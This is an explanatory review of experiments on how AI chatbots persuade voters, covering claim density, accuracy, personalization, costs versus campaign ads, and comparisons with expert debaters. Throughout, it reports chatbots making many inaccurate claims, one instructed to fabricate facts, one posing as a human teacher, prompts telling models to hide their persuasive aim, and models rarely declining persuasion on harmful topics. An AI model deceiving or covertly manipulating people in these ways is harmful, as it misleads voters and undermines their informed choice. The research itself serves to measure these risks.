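Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They counted the claims with GPT-4o, whose counts in a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all the randomized versions of the chatbots, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

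Rand, who was also a senior author of this study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that models persuade "by providing many factual claims that support their side." Because prompts were randomly assigned, the evidence for this is stronger than a simple correlation. But the information prompt also told models to cite experts, answer misconceptions and present their case with authority, any of which could persuade people by itself. With only eight prompts to compare, the correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain, with an estimate of 0.77 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

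The number of claims alone doesn't explain some of the results. The reward model led the Llama models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the reward model added. Grok-3 made the most claims of any model, about 35 per conversation under the information prompt, and moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 made 22 under the same prompt and moved opinion by 15.5 points. Persuasion presumably also depends on which facts a model chooses and how well it connects them to the argument.

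The researchers also asked participants how much they felt they had learned, in case the AI and human counters shared a bias toward certain styles of writing. These ratings showed the same pattern as the counts, but they are weaker evidence because people who have just changed their minds may be more likely to say they learned something.

### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o that could search the web rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted any score above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81 percent were accurate. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. However, every message in that comparison came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for the other models.

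The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation instead of 9, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Participants therefore received more than twice as many accurate claims, but the number of inaccurate ones rose from roughly two to more than ten. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent, and Grok-3's fell from 73 to 45 percent.

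Post-training showed a similar trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Newer and larger commercial models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 made a higher share of inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

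More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models that shared the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a detectable change in persuasion. Accuracy fell most when the number of claims rose sharply, perhaps because a model that has to supply 28 facts in a short conversation runs out of ones it can state accurately.

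This suggests that the errors are a by-product of making many claims. They could instead help persuade people, since a model can invent facts that support its argument. The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, its share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 scale points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The test is weak because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed the model's accuracy.

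A second analysis compared all the versions of the chatbots while holding the total number of claims constant. Versions that made more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments. In the third, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more opinion change, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. The versions also differed in other ways, including which model they used, so this does not prove that errors weaken an argument. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that falsehoods drive the effect, and Lin and colleagues had also found no link between accuracy and persuasion. A campaign might therefore keep most of the effect by giving its chatbot facts it had checked, though the British experiments did not test this.

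### All the factors together

A campaign would combine these factors. To estimate what it could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from the chatbot's underlying model, prompt, post-training and use of personal data. They made each prediction without using data from that conversation, which guards against selecting conversations that were persuasive by chance. They then measured how much participants' views had actually changed in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

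The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, four times the average, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conversations. If the effect faded as it did for the older GPT-4o, about six points would remain after a month. But the researchers did not measure how long the effect of these conversations lasted, and stronger initial effects may fade faster, just as the effect of conversation faded faster than that of the static message.

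The participants were not a representative sample of the British population, but the model-scale results changed little when the researchers reweighted them to match the census on age, sex and education. The researchers expect the relative importance of the factors to generalize better than the size of the effects. They also think there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that the gains from larger models may already be shrinking.

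Their main reservation is that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and people may not sit through them outside a paid survey. Participants stayed for seven turns when two were enough, which suggests that many found the exchange interesting. But they had volunteered for a study, and outside one, the prompt that produces 28 claims might be the most likely to make a voter leave.

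### Whether personalization matters

Personalization, or fitting a message to what is known about a person, has worried researchers and journalists since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target political advertisements in 2016. Language models could make it much cheaper by writing a different argument for every voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalization. They gave models the participant's initial rating and written explanation, trained models on conversations that included such information, and gave the reward model personal data to help it choose replies. The last two methods also used characteristics such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

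Together, these personalization methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None added a full point. Personalization therefore made a chatbot about 5 percent more persuasive, a much smaller gain than the information prompt produced.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seem to have found a far stronger effect. They had 900 Americans debate a social or political question for ten minutes, either with another person or with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the study began. Each participant argued for a side chosen at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent rose by 81 percent (confidence interval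 26 to 161 percent).

The 81 percent figure compares personalized GPT-4 with a human opponent who had no personal data, so it combines the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent compared with a human, which was not statistically significant. Together, the two figures imply that personalization raised GPT-4's own odds by roughly half. That is a large effect, but it comes from about 150 debates in each group, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Small studies that barely reach this threshold tend to overestimate the effect they find.

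Personalization could also help more in the debates, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. They found no difference in style between personalized and ordinary debates, and suspect that GPT-4 used the data to pick which issues to raise. With seven turns and many claims, a chatbot in the British experiments could cover several issues and see which ones the participant cared about. Even the versions without personal data had instructions to respond to what the person said. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing something about people in advance, beyond what a chatbot learns by talking with them.

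Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that personal data didn't make single messages more persuasive either, even though these offer no such chance to adapt and so should benefit more from it. They had GPT-4 write messages on four issues, some tailored to as many as nine of the reader's characteristics. Averaged across the issues, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored messages were significantly worse. Using nine characteristics worked no better than using one.

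Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved opinion by only 3.1 points, half as much as generic ones, so a campaign with poor data could do worse by personalizing its messages than by sending generic ones. The results do not rule out a small benefit from personalizing. The reported significance level implies a confidence interval for the difference of about −3.6 to +0.9 points, which includes the 0.43 points found in the later British study.

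Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages were little more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when they matched their personalities, but the study did not measure whether opinions changed.

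Most of these results are consistent with a small benefit from using personal data. The British estimate deserves the most weight because it compares the same kinds of chatbot with and without personal data, measures opinions directly and has by far the largest sample. Most of the other studies could not detect a gain of half a point, which helps explain why some found nothing. Salvi and colleagues' short debates are the main exception, and a larger experiment in the same format would show whether their effect replicates.

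All five studies used fairly limited personal information, mostly demographics, a personality measure or a short statement of opinion. None tested a chatbot that could draw on months of private conversations with someone. They also looked only at the content of messages, but a campaign can also use personal data to decide whom to contact, much as Working America chose its audience.

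## Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements, and the cost of reaching voters

Lin and colleagues could only compare their chatbots with advertising figures from older studies, but two Yale University studies tested chatbots and campaign advertisements on the same kind of participants. In Chen and colleagues' experiments of 2024 and 2025, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer chatbots did better than advertisements. Participants in both studies had already agreed to take part in a survey. The 2025 study also estimated the cost of getting a voter into a conversation, which turned out to be the main obstacle for campaigns.

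### Claude and campaign videos

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues asked 5,198 Americans recruited through Prolific whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The control group watched an unrelated video. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher talks about good students whose immigration status put college out of reach. The researchers chose this video because it had changed many minds in an earlier experiment. Everyone else talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented itself as an AI to half of them and posed as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, to the other half.

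The researchers averaged three questions about help for immigrant students into a five-point scale. Claude moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. When 3,412 participants answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, a little over half their original size. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Having Claude pose as a human made no difference.

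A three-minute video is much longer than most campaign advertisements, so a second experiment in March 2025 used advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advertisements and the chatbot argued for the tuition policy, for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Claude did slightly better on tuition and the minimum wage, but the advertisement did better on restrooms, raising support by 9.8 percentage points compared with Claude's 6.0. Across all three issues, the share of people persuaded differed by only 0.1 percentage points, though the advertisements had a small but statistically significant lead on the five-point scale. The researchers did not question these participants again, so the evidence on lasting effects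 covers only Claude 3.5 and the three-minute video.

Claude might have been more persuasive if prompted differently. Its instructions drew on training materials for canvassers and told it to listen, show compassion and keep each reply to 60 words. In a typical conversation it wrote fewer than 300 words. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that a deep canvassing prompt was less effective than simply telling a model to persuade.

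### The newer models

For the 2026 study, Chen, Kalla and Le dropped the canvassing instructions. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people from Prolific and tested four models on tuition and the minimum wage. The models were xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words over about seven turns. The table compares the models' average effect with the March results, in percentage points.

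| Issue and date | Chatbots | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition, March 2025 (Claude 3.7 only) | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Tuition, August 2025 (four models) | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Minimum wage, March 2025 (Claude 3.7 only) | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 (four models) | 13.6 | 5.9 (March result, reweighted) |

On tuition, the chatbots' effect was about one and a half times that of the advertisement, and even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, raised support by 18.8 points. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers moved these people into the control group and used the advertisement's effect from the March experiment. They reweighted the March participants to resemble the August ones in age, party, earlier opinions and other characteristics, which lowered the effect from 9.7 to 5.9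 points. A lower figure makes sense, because the August sample leaned further left and the advertisement argued a conservative position. But reweighting can only correct for characteristics that the survey measured. Without reweighting, the chatbots' lead on this issue shrinks from 7.7 points to 3.9.

These figures do not clearly show how much the models had improved. On tuition, the August chatbots persuaded the same share of people as Claude 3.7 had in March. They led the advertisement in August because its effect had fallen, although it was the same 43-second video. The August participants already favored the tuition policy more, which left fewer people to win over. If that explains the advertisement's decline, the chatbots matched the March result with an audience that was harder to persuade, which would be an improvement. On the five-point scale, the chatbots' effect rose by about a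 fifth on both issues, but longer replies and different instructions could explain this as well as better models could.

Participants also spent more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. The survey allowed up to 500 seconds for a conversation, long enough to watch the tuition advertisement eleven times. Showing several different advertisements in that time might have narrowed the gap.

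### Which models persuaded most

In November 2025 the researchers ran another experiment with 6,157 people, this time without an advertisement. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both issues and both directions of argument, Claude moved 18.7 percent of people, GPT-5 moved 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 moved 14.7 percent and Grok 4 moved 11.8 percent. Claude had also come first in August, on both issues, while Grok had come last on tuition and narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

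The researchers describe this ranking as stable, and it was the same for both issues in November. But each figure is an average across two sets of instructions, and GPT-5's results differed greatly between them. With the instructions that suited it best, GPT-5 moved 20.4 percent of people and Claude moved 20.3 percent. A campaign would test its instructions and keep the ones that worked, so for practical purposes the two models tied.

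All the models were better at moving people toward the liberal position than toward the conservative one. In November they moved between 17 and 26 percent of people when they argued for the policies, and between 8 and 12 percent when they argued against them. Participants' own views determined which side they heard, so the two groups contained different people. The difference in results may be because conservatives who join Prolific are unusually open to persuasion, or because these two policies are easier to defend than to attack.

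The models almost never refused. In August every chatbot argued its assigned side. The only exception in November was one conversation in which Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides. So few refusals are unsurprising, since the minimum wage and college tuition are ordinary political subjects. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post by FAR.AI, reports that four leading models tested in August 2025 also nearly always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time. Newer GPT and Claude models did better on this test, while Gemini did worse. The model itself would therefore rarely refuse a campaign with an ordinary message.

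### When instructions to use facts backfire

The two sets of instructions tested the British finding that information makes chatbots persuasive. Half of the chatbots received a plain prompt to persuade the user and be concise. The other half received Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt, word for word. That prompt had raised the average effect by 27 percent in Britain, but it made little difference overall at Yale, because some models became more persuasive and others less.

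| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) | Plain prompt (scale points) | Information prompt (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
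| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In scale points, which also capture smaller movements, the information prompt made every model more persuasive except the two from OpenAI. GPT-5 was less persuasive with the prompt on both issues and in both directions. When it argued for a higher minimum wage, its effect fell from 28.4 to 6.4 percentage points. This can't be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.5 had one of the largest effects in the British experiments with the same prompt.

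To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le analyzed 4,790 of the November conversations. They gave samples to a small version of GPT-5, which proposed ten persuasion strategies that might explain the differences. GPT-5.2 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. GPT-5 clearly followed the instruction to use evidence, since its rating for named sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. But with the information prompt, it asked people fewer questions about their situation, expressed less sympathy and seldom urged them to act. It also hedged more than any other model. Claude's style changed much less, apart from fewer moral appeals and direct rebuttals.

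One transcript shows how an evidence-heavy conversation can become less persuasive. The chatbot had to argue against a $15 minimum wage. It explained that $15 would be too high for rural areas and too low for expensive cities, then asked for the person's county, household type and working hours so that it could compare two policies. The analysis is careful, but someone who wants a higher minimum wage could conclude that the main problem with $15 is that it is too low.

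Calls to action had the strongest link with opinion change. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.38 more scale points of opinion change. GPT-5's rating fell by 0.6 when its prompt changed, which at face value would explain nearly all of the 0.24 scale points it lost. But the cause may run the other way, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person agrees with it. In another published transcript, the chatbot suggests this right after saying that it and the person are on the same page. The hedging ratings are also doubtful, since they barely correlated with a human rater's (0.11). A technical fault in August kept the researchers from recording GPT-4.1's conversations, so there are no transcripts that could explain its loss.

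The prompts differed in more than their use of facts. The information prompt included instructions to hide the model's aim and avoid emotional appeals, but none to keep replies concise. One published conversation opens with the chatbot introducing itself as an AI designed to persuade, which the information prompt forbids. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that persuasion halved when people were told both that a chatbot had such an aim and that it had been ordered to hide it. Hiding the aim should therefore have made the information prompt more persuasive, regardless of the facts. The effect of the facts may be smaller than the table suggests for Claude and Grok, and more negative for GPT.

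In the Yale study, a chatbot's use of sources and numbers had no detectable link with opinion change. In the British study, each additional claim went with more persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of claims closely tracked persuasion. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the British researchers counted factual claims, while the Yale rating captured how prominently a chatbot cited institutions and statistics. A chatbot can make twenty claims without naming a source, and a model that already makes many claims may gain little from being told to add references. Together, the results still suggest that supplying information helps, but they don't support the stronger idea that telling any model to concentrate on facts will make it more persuasive.

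### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues criticized earlier academic and company tests for ignoring the cost of reaching people. They estimated the cost of persuading one voter with advertisements and with chatbots, starting from an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly the effect both methods still had five weeks after the first experiment.

For advertisements, they assumed that only 1 percent of the survey effect would remain in real life, where people are distracted or look away. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube advertisement had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so persuading one person would cost about $100.

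To estimate the cost for chatbots, the researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, bringing the cost of each to $3.68. They assumed that these conversations would be as persuasive as those in the survey, so that one in 20 would persuade somebody, at a cost of $74 per person persuaded. They also tried offering people $1 to chat, and estimated the cost of recruiting on Prolific.

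| | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper because, in the model, an advertisement keeps only 1 percent of its survey effect while a conversation keeps all of its effect. This makes one conversation worth 100 advertisement views, though it costs the same as 48 to 74. The 1 percent figure was the lowest guess in the researchers' survey of experts. With the median guess of about 14 percent, a conversation would be worth seven views, and the cost of persuading someone by advertisement would fall to about $7. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements lose about 98 percent or more of their survey effect.

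Advertisements probably do lose most of their effect outside a survey, since field experiments on ordinary campaigning have usually found very small effects. The researchers chose the low figure partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But conversations probably lose some of their effect too. The researchers saw in the transcripts that people who came from Facebook and Instagram engaged less than people from Prolific. If a conversation outside the survey had half the effect, the chatbot costs would double to between $96 and $148.

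The article calls the people persuaded "votes," but the experiment measured support for a tuition policy. Changing someone's vote for a candidate is harder and would cost more. The article also gives 5 points as the lasting effect on the tuition question, but the appendix reports about 7. Five is closer to the average of the three immigration questions. Using 7 would lower every cost in the table by the same proportion, so the comparison would not change.

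### Why cheap persuasion was hard to scale

A low cost per person doesn't help much if few people are available at that price. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States. If every one of them talked with the chatbot, the model predicts that 5,500 would change their minds. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. Even with the 99 percent discount, the advertising would persuade about 21,000 of them.

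Facebook and Instagram have a far larger audience than Prolific, but hardly anyone there chatted with the chatbot. The advertisements that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts, or 264 for each conversation. Offering a dollar brought in more people, but of the 248 who took the paid survey, 168 left an email address to collect the money and only 102 wrote anything to the chatbot. If the advertisement offering a dollar reached 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would write at least two messages and about 57,000 would change their minds. That is more than the YouTube estimate, but half the adult population would have to see the advertisement. The researchers also suspect that people respond more readily to a university than they would to a campaign.

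Several of these inputs have changed since early 2025. The advertisement in the newer tuition experiment was only two-thirds as persuasive as the chatbots. If that difference lasted, the advertising cost would rise from $100 to about $150. The 2026 study had no follow-up, so it provides no new estimate of lasting effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a longer follow-up, in which 14 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share of the 13 points that Chen and colleagues initially measured remained, each persuaded voter would cost about $130 to $200. The effects of advertisements would presumably fade too, but none of these studies measured them over the same period.

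Running the model made up five cents of a conversation that cost at least $2.39, so even a free model would lower the cost by only about 2 percent. Recruitment is almost the entire expense for a campaign, but a company that slanted its chatbot's answers, or an intruder who gained control of them, would have no recruitment costs because people already use the chatbot. Six major chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users between them in March 2025, and use has grown since. Chen, Kalla and Le consider such an intrusion a serious danger because people increasingly ask AI systems for political information. Their experiments did not test it, since all of their participants talked with a chatbot as part of a survey.

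### Exposure and persuasiveness

Tappin, who also worked on the British experiments, develops this difficulty into a general argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). The total effect of a message is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

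The Yale figures fit this argument. In November, the most persuasive combination of model and prompt moved less than twice as many people as the least persuasive, while the potential audience on YouTube was almost 400 times as large as the one on Prolific. A campaign choosing between a better chatbot and a larger audience would usually gain more from the larger audience.

But the two quantities aren't independent, because formats that require attention tend to reach fewer people, as the failed invitations on Facebook and Instagram show. A ten-minute conversation and a glance at an advertisement each count as one exposure, yet the cost model treats the conversation as 100 times more effective outside a survey. If a difference that large is real, format can matter as much as reach. Tappin's argument is most convincing for messages of the same kind, such as two advertisements or two chatbots.

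### How many votes could change

Suppose that in an election with 10 million voters, 2 percent of them, or 200,000 people, talk with a chatbot that argues for one candidate, and 3 in 100 of those people switch to that candidate. This rate is a little below the one in 25 that Lin and colleagues found in the United States, because some of the people who talk with the chatbot will already support its candidate. If a third of the 6,000 switches last until election day, the candidate gains 2,000 votes and the opponent loses 2,000, so the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points.

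The change in the margin is twice the product of the share of voters reached, the share of those voters who switch, and the share of switches that last. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions listed in that row.

| Assumption | Lasting switches | Change in margin (votes) | Change in margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.04 |
| 50% of voters reached | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
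| 10 in 100 switch | 6,700 | 13,300 | 0.13 |
| All switches last | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.12 |
| 14% of switches last | 840 | 1,680 | 0.02 |
| 10% reached, 10 in 100 switch, all last | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2.0 |

Reach has the most room to grow. Going from 2 to 50 percent of voters multiplies the result by 25, while making every switch permanent only triples it. Holding the conversations in the last few days before the election is a cheaper way to increase the result, because the effect has little time to fade. The row with the largest change assumes a switching rate seen in Canada and Poland, switches that all last, and an audience of a million. No experiment has come close to producing all three together.

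Even 2 percent is ambitious for a campaign that has to recruit people itself. If all 10 million voters saw the paid advertisement from the Yale test and responded at the same rate, about 88,000 would write two or more messages, fewer than half of the 200,000 in the example. Each lasting change would also cost more than in the Yale model, which assumes that five conversations in 100 have a lasting effect on an opinion about tuition. In this example only one in 100 has a lasting effect on a vote, so at the same price per conversation, each lasting switch would cost between $239 and $368.

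These estimates assume that the opponent does nothing. If the other side runs an equally persuasive chatbot, reaches as many voters and keeps as many of its converts, the two effects cancel and the margin stays the same, even though thousands of people change their votes. If the other side reaches only half as many voters, the first side keeps a net gain of 0.02 points. With equal reach, a chatbot that wins over four in 100 voters against an opponent's three would move the margin by only about 0.013 points, or some 1,300 votes. If both sides reached 50 percent of voters, the same advantage would move it by a third of a percentage point.

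## Chatbots compared with expert human persuaders, and effects on political action

Campaigns rely on people to talk with voters, but chatbots could do some of that work. How useful they would be depends partly on how they compare with skilled people and partly on whether voters act after the conversation. Most experiments on AI persuasion compare chatbots with advertisements, written messages or other chatbots, and measure opinions rather than actions. In a British study from 2026, AI models changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In another British study that year, a short conversation with a chatbot made people much more likely to sign a real petition, but the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

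### An earlier contest with amateurs

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had already compared a model with people who had money at stake. They recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz in February 2025. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and most of them had a partner who tried to influence their choices by text chat. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The most persuasive humans won a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee.

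Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human partners. Someone who ignored their partner would have agreed about half the time, so Claude shifted answers by roughly 17.5 percentage points and the humans by about 10. Claude's lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7 percent of the time with Claude and 35.4 percent of the time with humans. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by around one point per question.

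People are not very attached to their answers in a trivia quiz, so this is weak evidence about changing political views. The human persuaders were also survey participants with no training and no time to prepare.

### The experts and their rewards

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or legalizing assisted suicide. They then had a written conversation with either a human persuader or an AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations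 typically lasted 14 minutes. The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were given the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments with 19 models.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote, had three weeks' notice, and received £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8.50, based on how they did relative to AI. The four best debaters won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

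The researchers selected another group through a three-week tournament. In it, 1,154 ordinary participants competed in four rounds, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the debaters.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
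|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters. The debaters' figures in the table pool several experiments. Within the debaters' own experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before they were coached and 4.1 points after. Coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters talk to the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by only one point after coaching, which could be due to chance.

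The researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader, since averages could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the models. They found nobody above the AI average. The best individual, a coached debater, was four points below it. Most persuaders had around 10 to 20 conversations per experiment, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, so the researchers used a method that pulls each estimate toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than chance would produce.

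The lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial support for the position was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose initial support was fairly high (the 75th).

### Speed and volume

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The models averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers limited some models to about 51 words per reply and made them wait 92 seconds. The restricted models did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the models were 4.2 points more persuasive. The whole lead over the best-prepared humans therefore came from writing more, writing faster, or both, but the experiment can't show which because it restricted length and speed together.

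Hackenburg and colleagues think the underlying cause is the number of facts. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated them lower, especially on the strength of their arguments and how much participants felt they had learned. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

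One comparison fits this explanation less well. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Debaters may choose their facts better, or connect them more closely to what the other person has said. The number of facts probably explains much of the difference between a fast model and a slow one, but less of the difference between models and people.

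The experiment's rules also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch during the conversation. The researchers blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, but acknowledge that this may have put people at a disadvantage compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. Campaign volunteers, for example, could send paragraphs researched in advance, which might close part of the gap if volume is what matters.

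### Why a better persuader may still have limited influence

The experiments tested only written conversation, and a later revision of the study has the narrower title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In person, a speaker can draw on rapport and reputation, and can talk much faster than most people type. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier findings that political video is only slightly more persuasive than text, and that attentive listening does not make a video conversation more persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that speech would reverse the result. The experts were also strangers to the participants, and a friend, a doctor or a local official may be more persuasive than a stranger.

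The researchers also point out that websites can keep automated accounts out, and that reach may matter more than persuasiveness, as one of them, Tappin, has argued. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, considers getting people's attention a harder problem than persuasiveness, which he calls the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026).

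In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a canvasser's first task is to stop a voter from closing the door. The experiments gave every persuader a willing listener, so they left out a large part of a canvasser's work. Campaigns also had to get voters to engage when they tried AI text conversations before the 2026 midterms, a practice CBS News describes in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

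The canvassers' results allow a rough estimate of how many votes AI could change. Canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points when their audience was paid. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, campaign contact shortly before a general election won over about one voter in 800. If AI's effect were also nearly double the canvassers' outside the survey, it would win over roughly one in 400. This assumes that British fundraisers arguing about policy are comparable to American campaigns arguing for candidates, which is doubtful. Even if AI is much more persuasive than canvassers, it may change few votes in a general election, because canvassers change very few.

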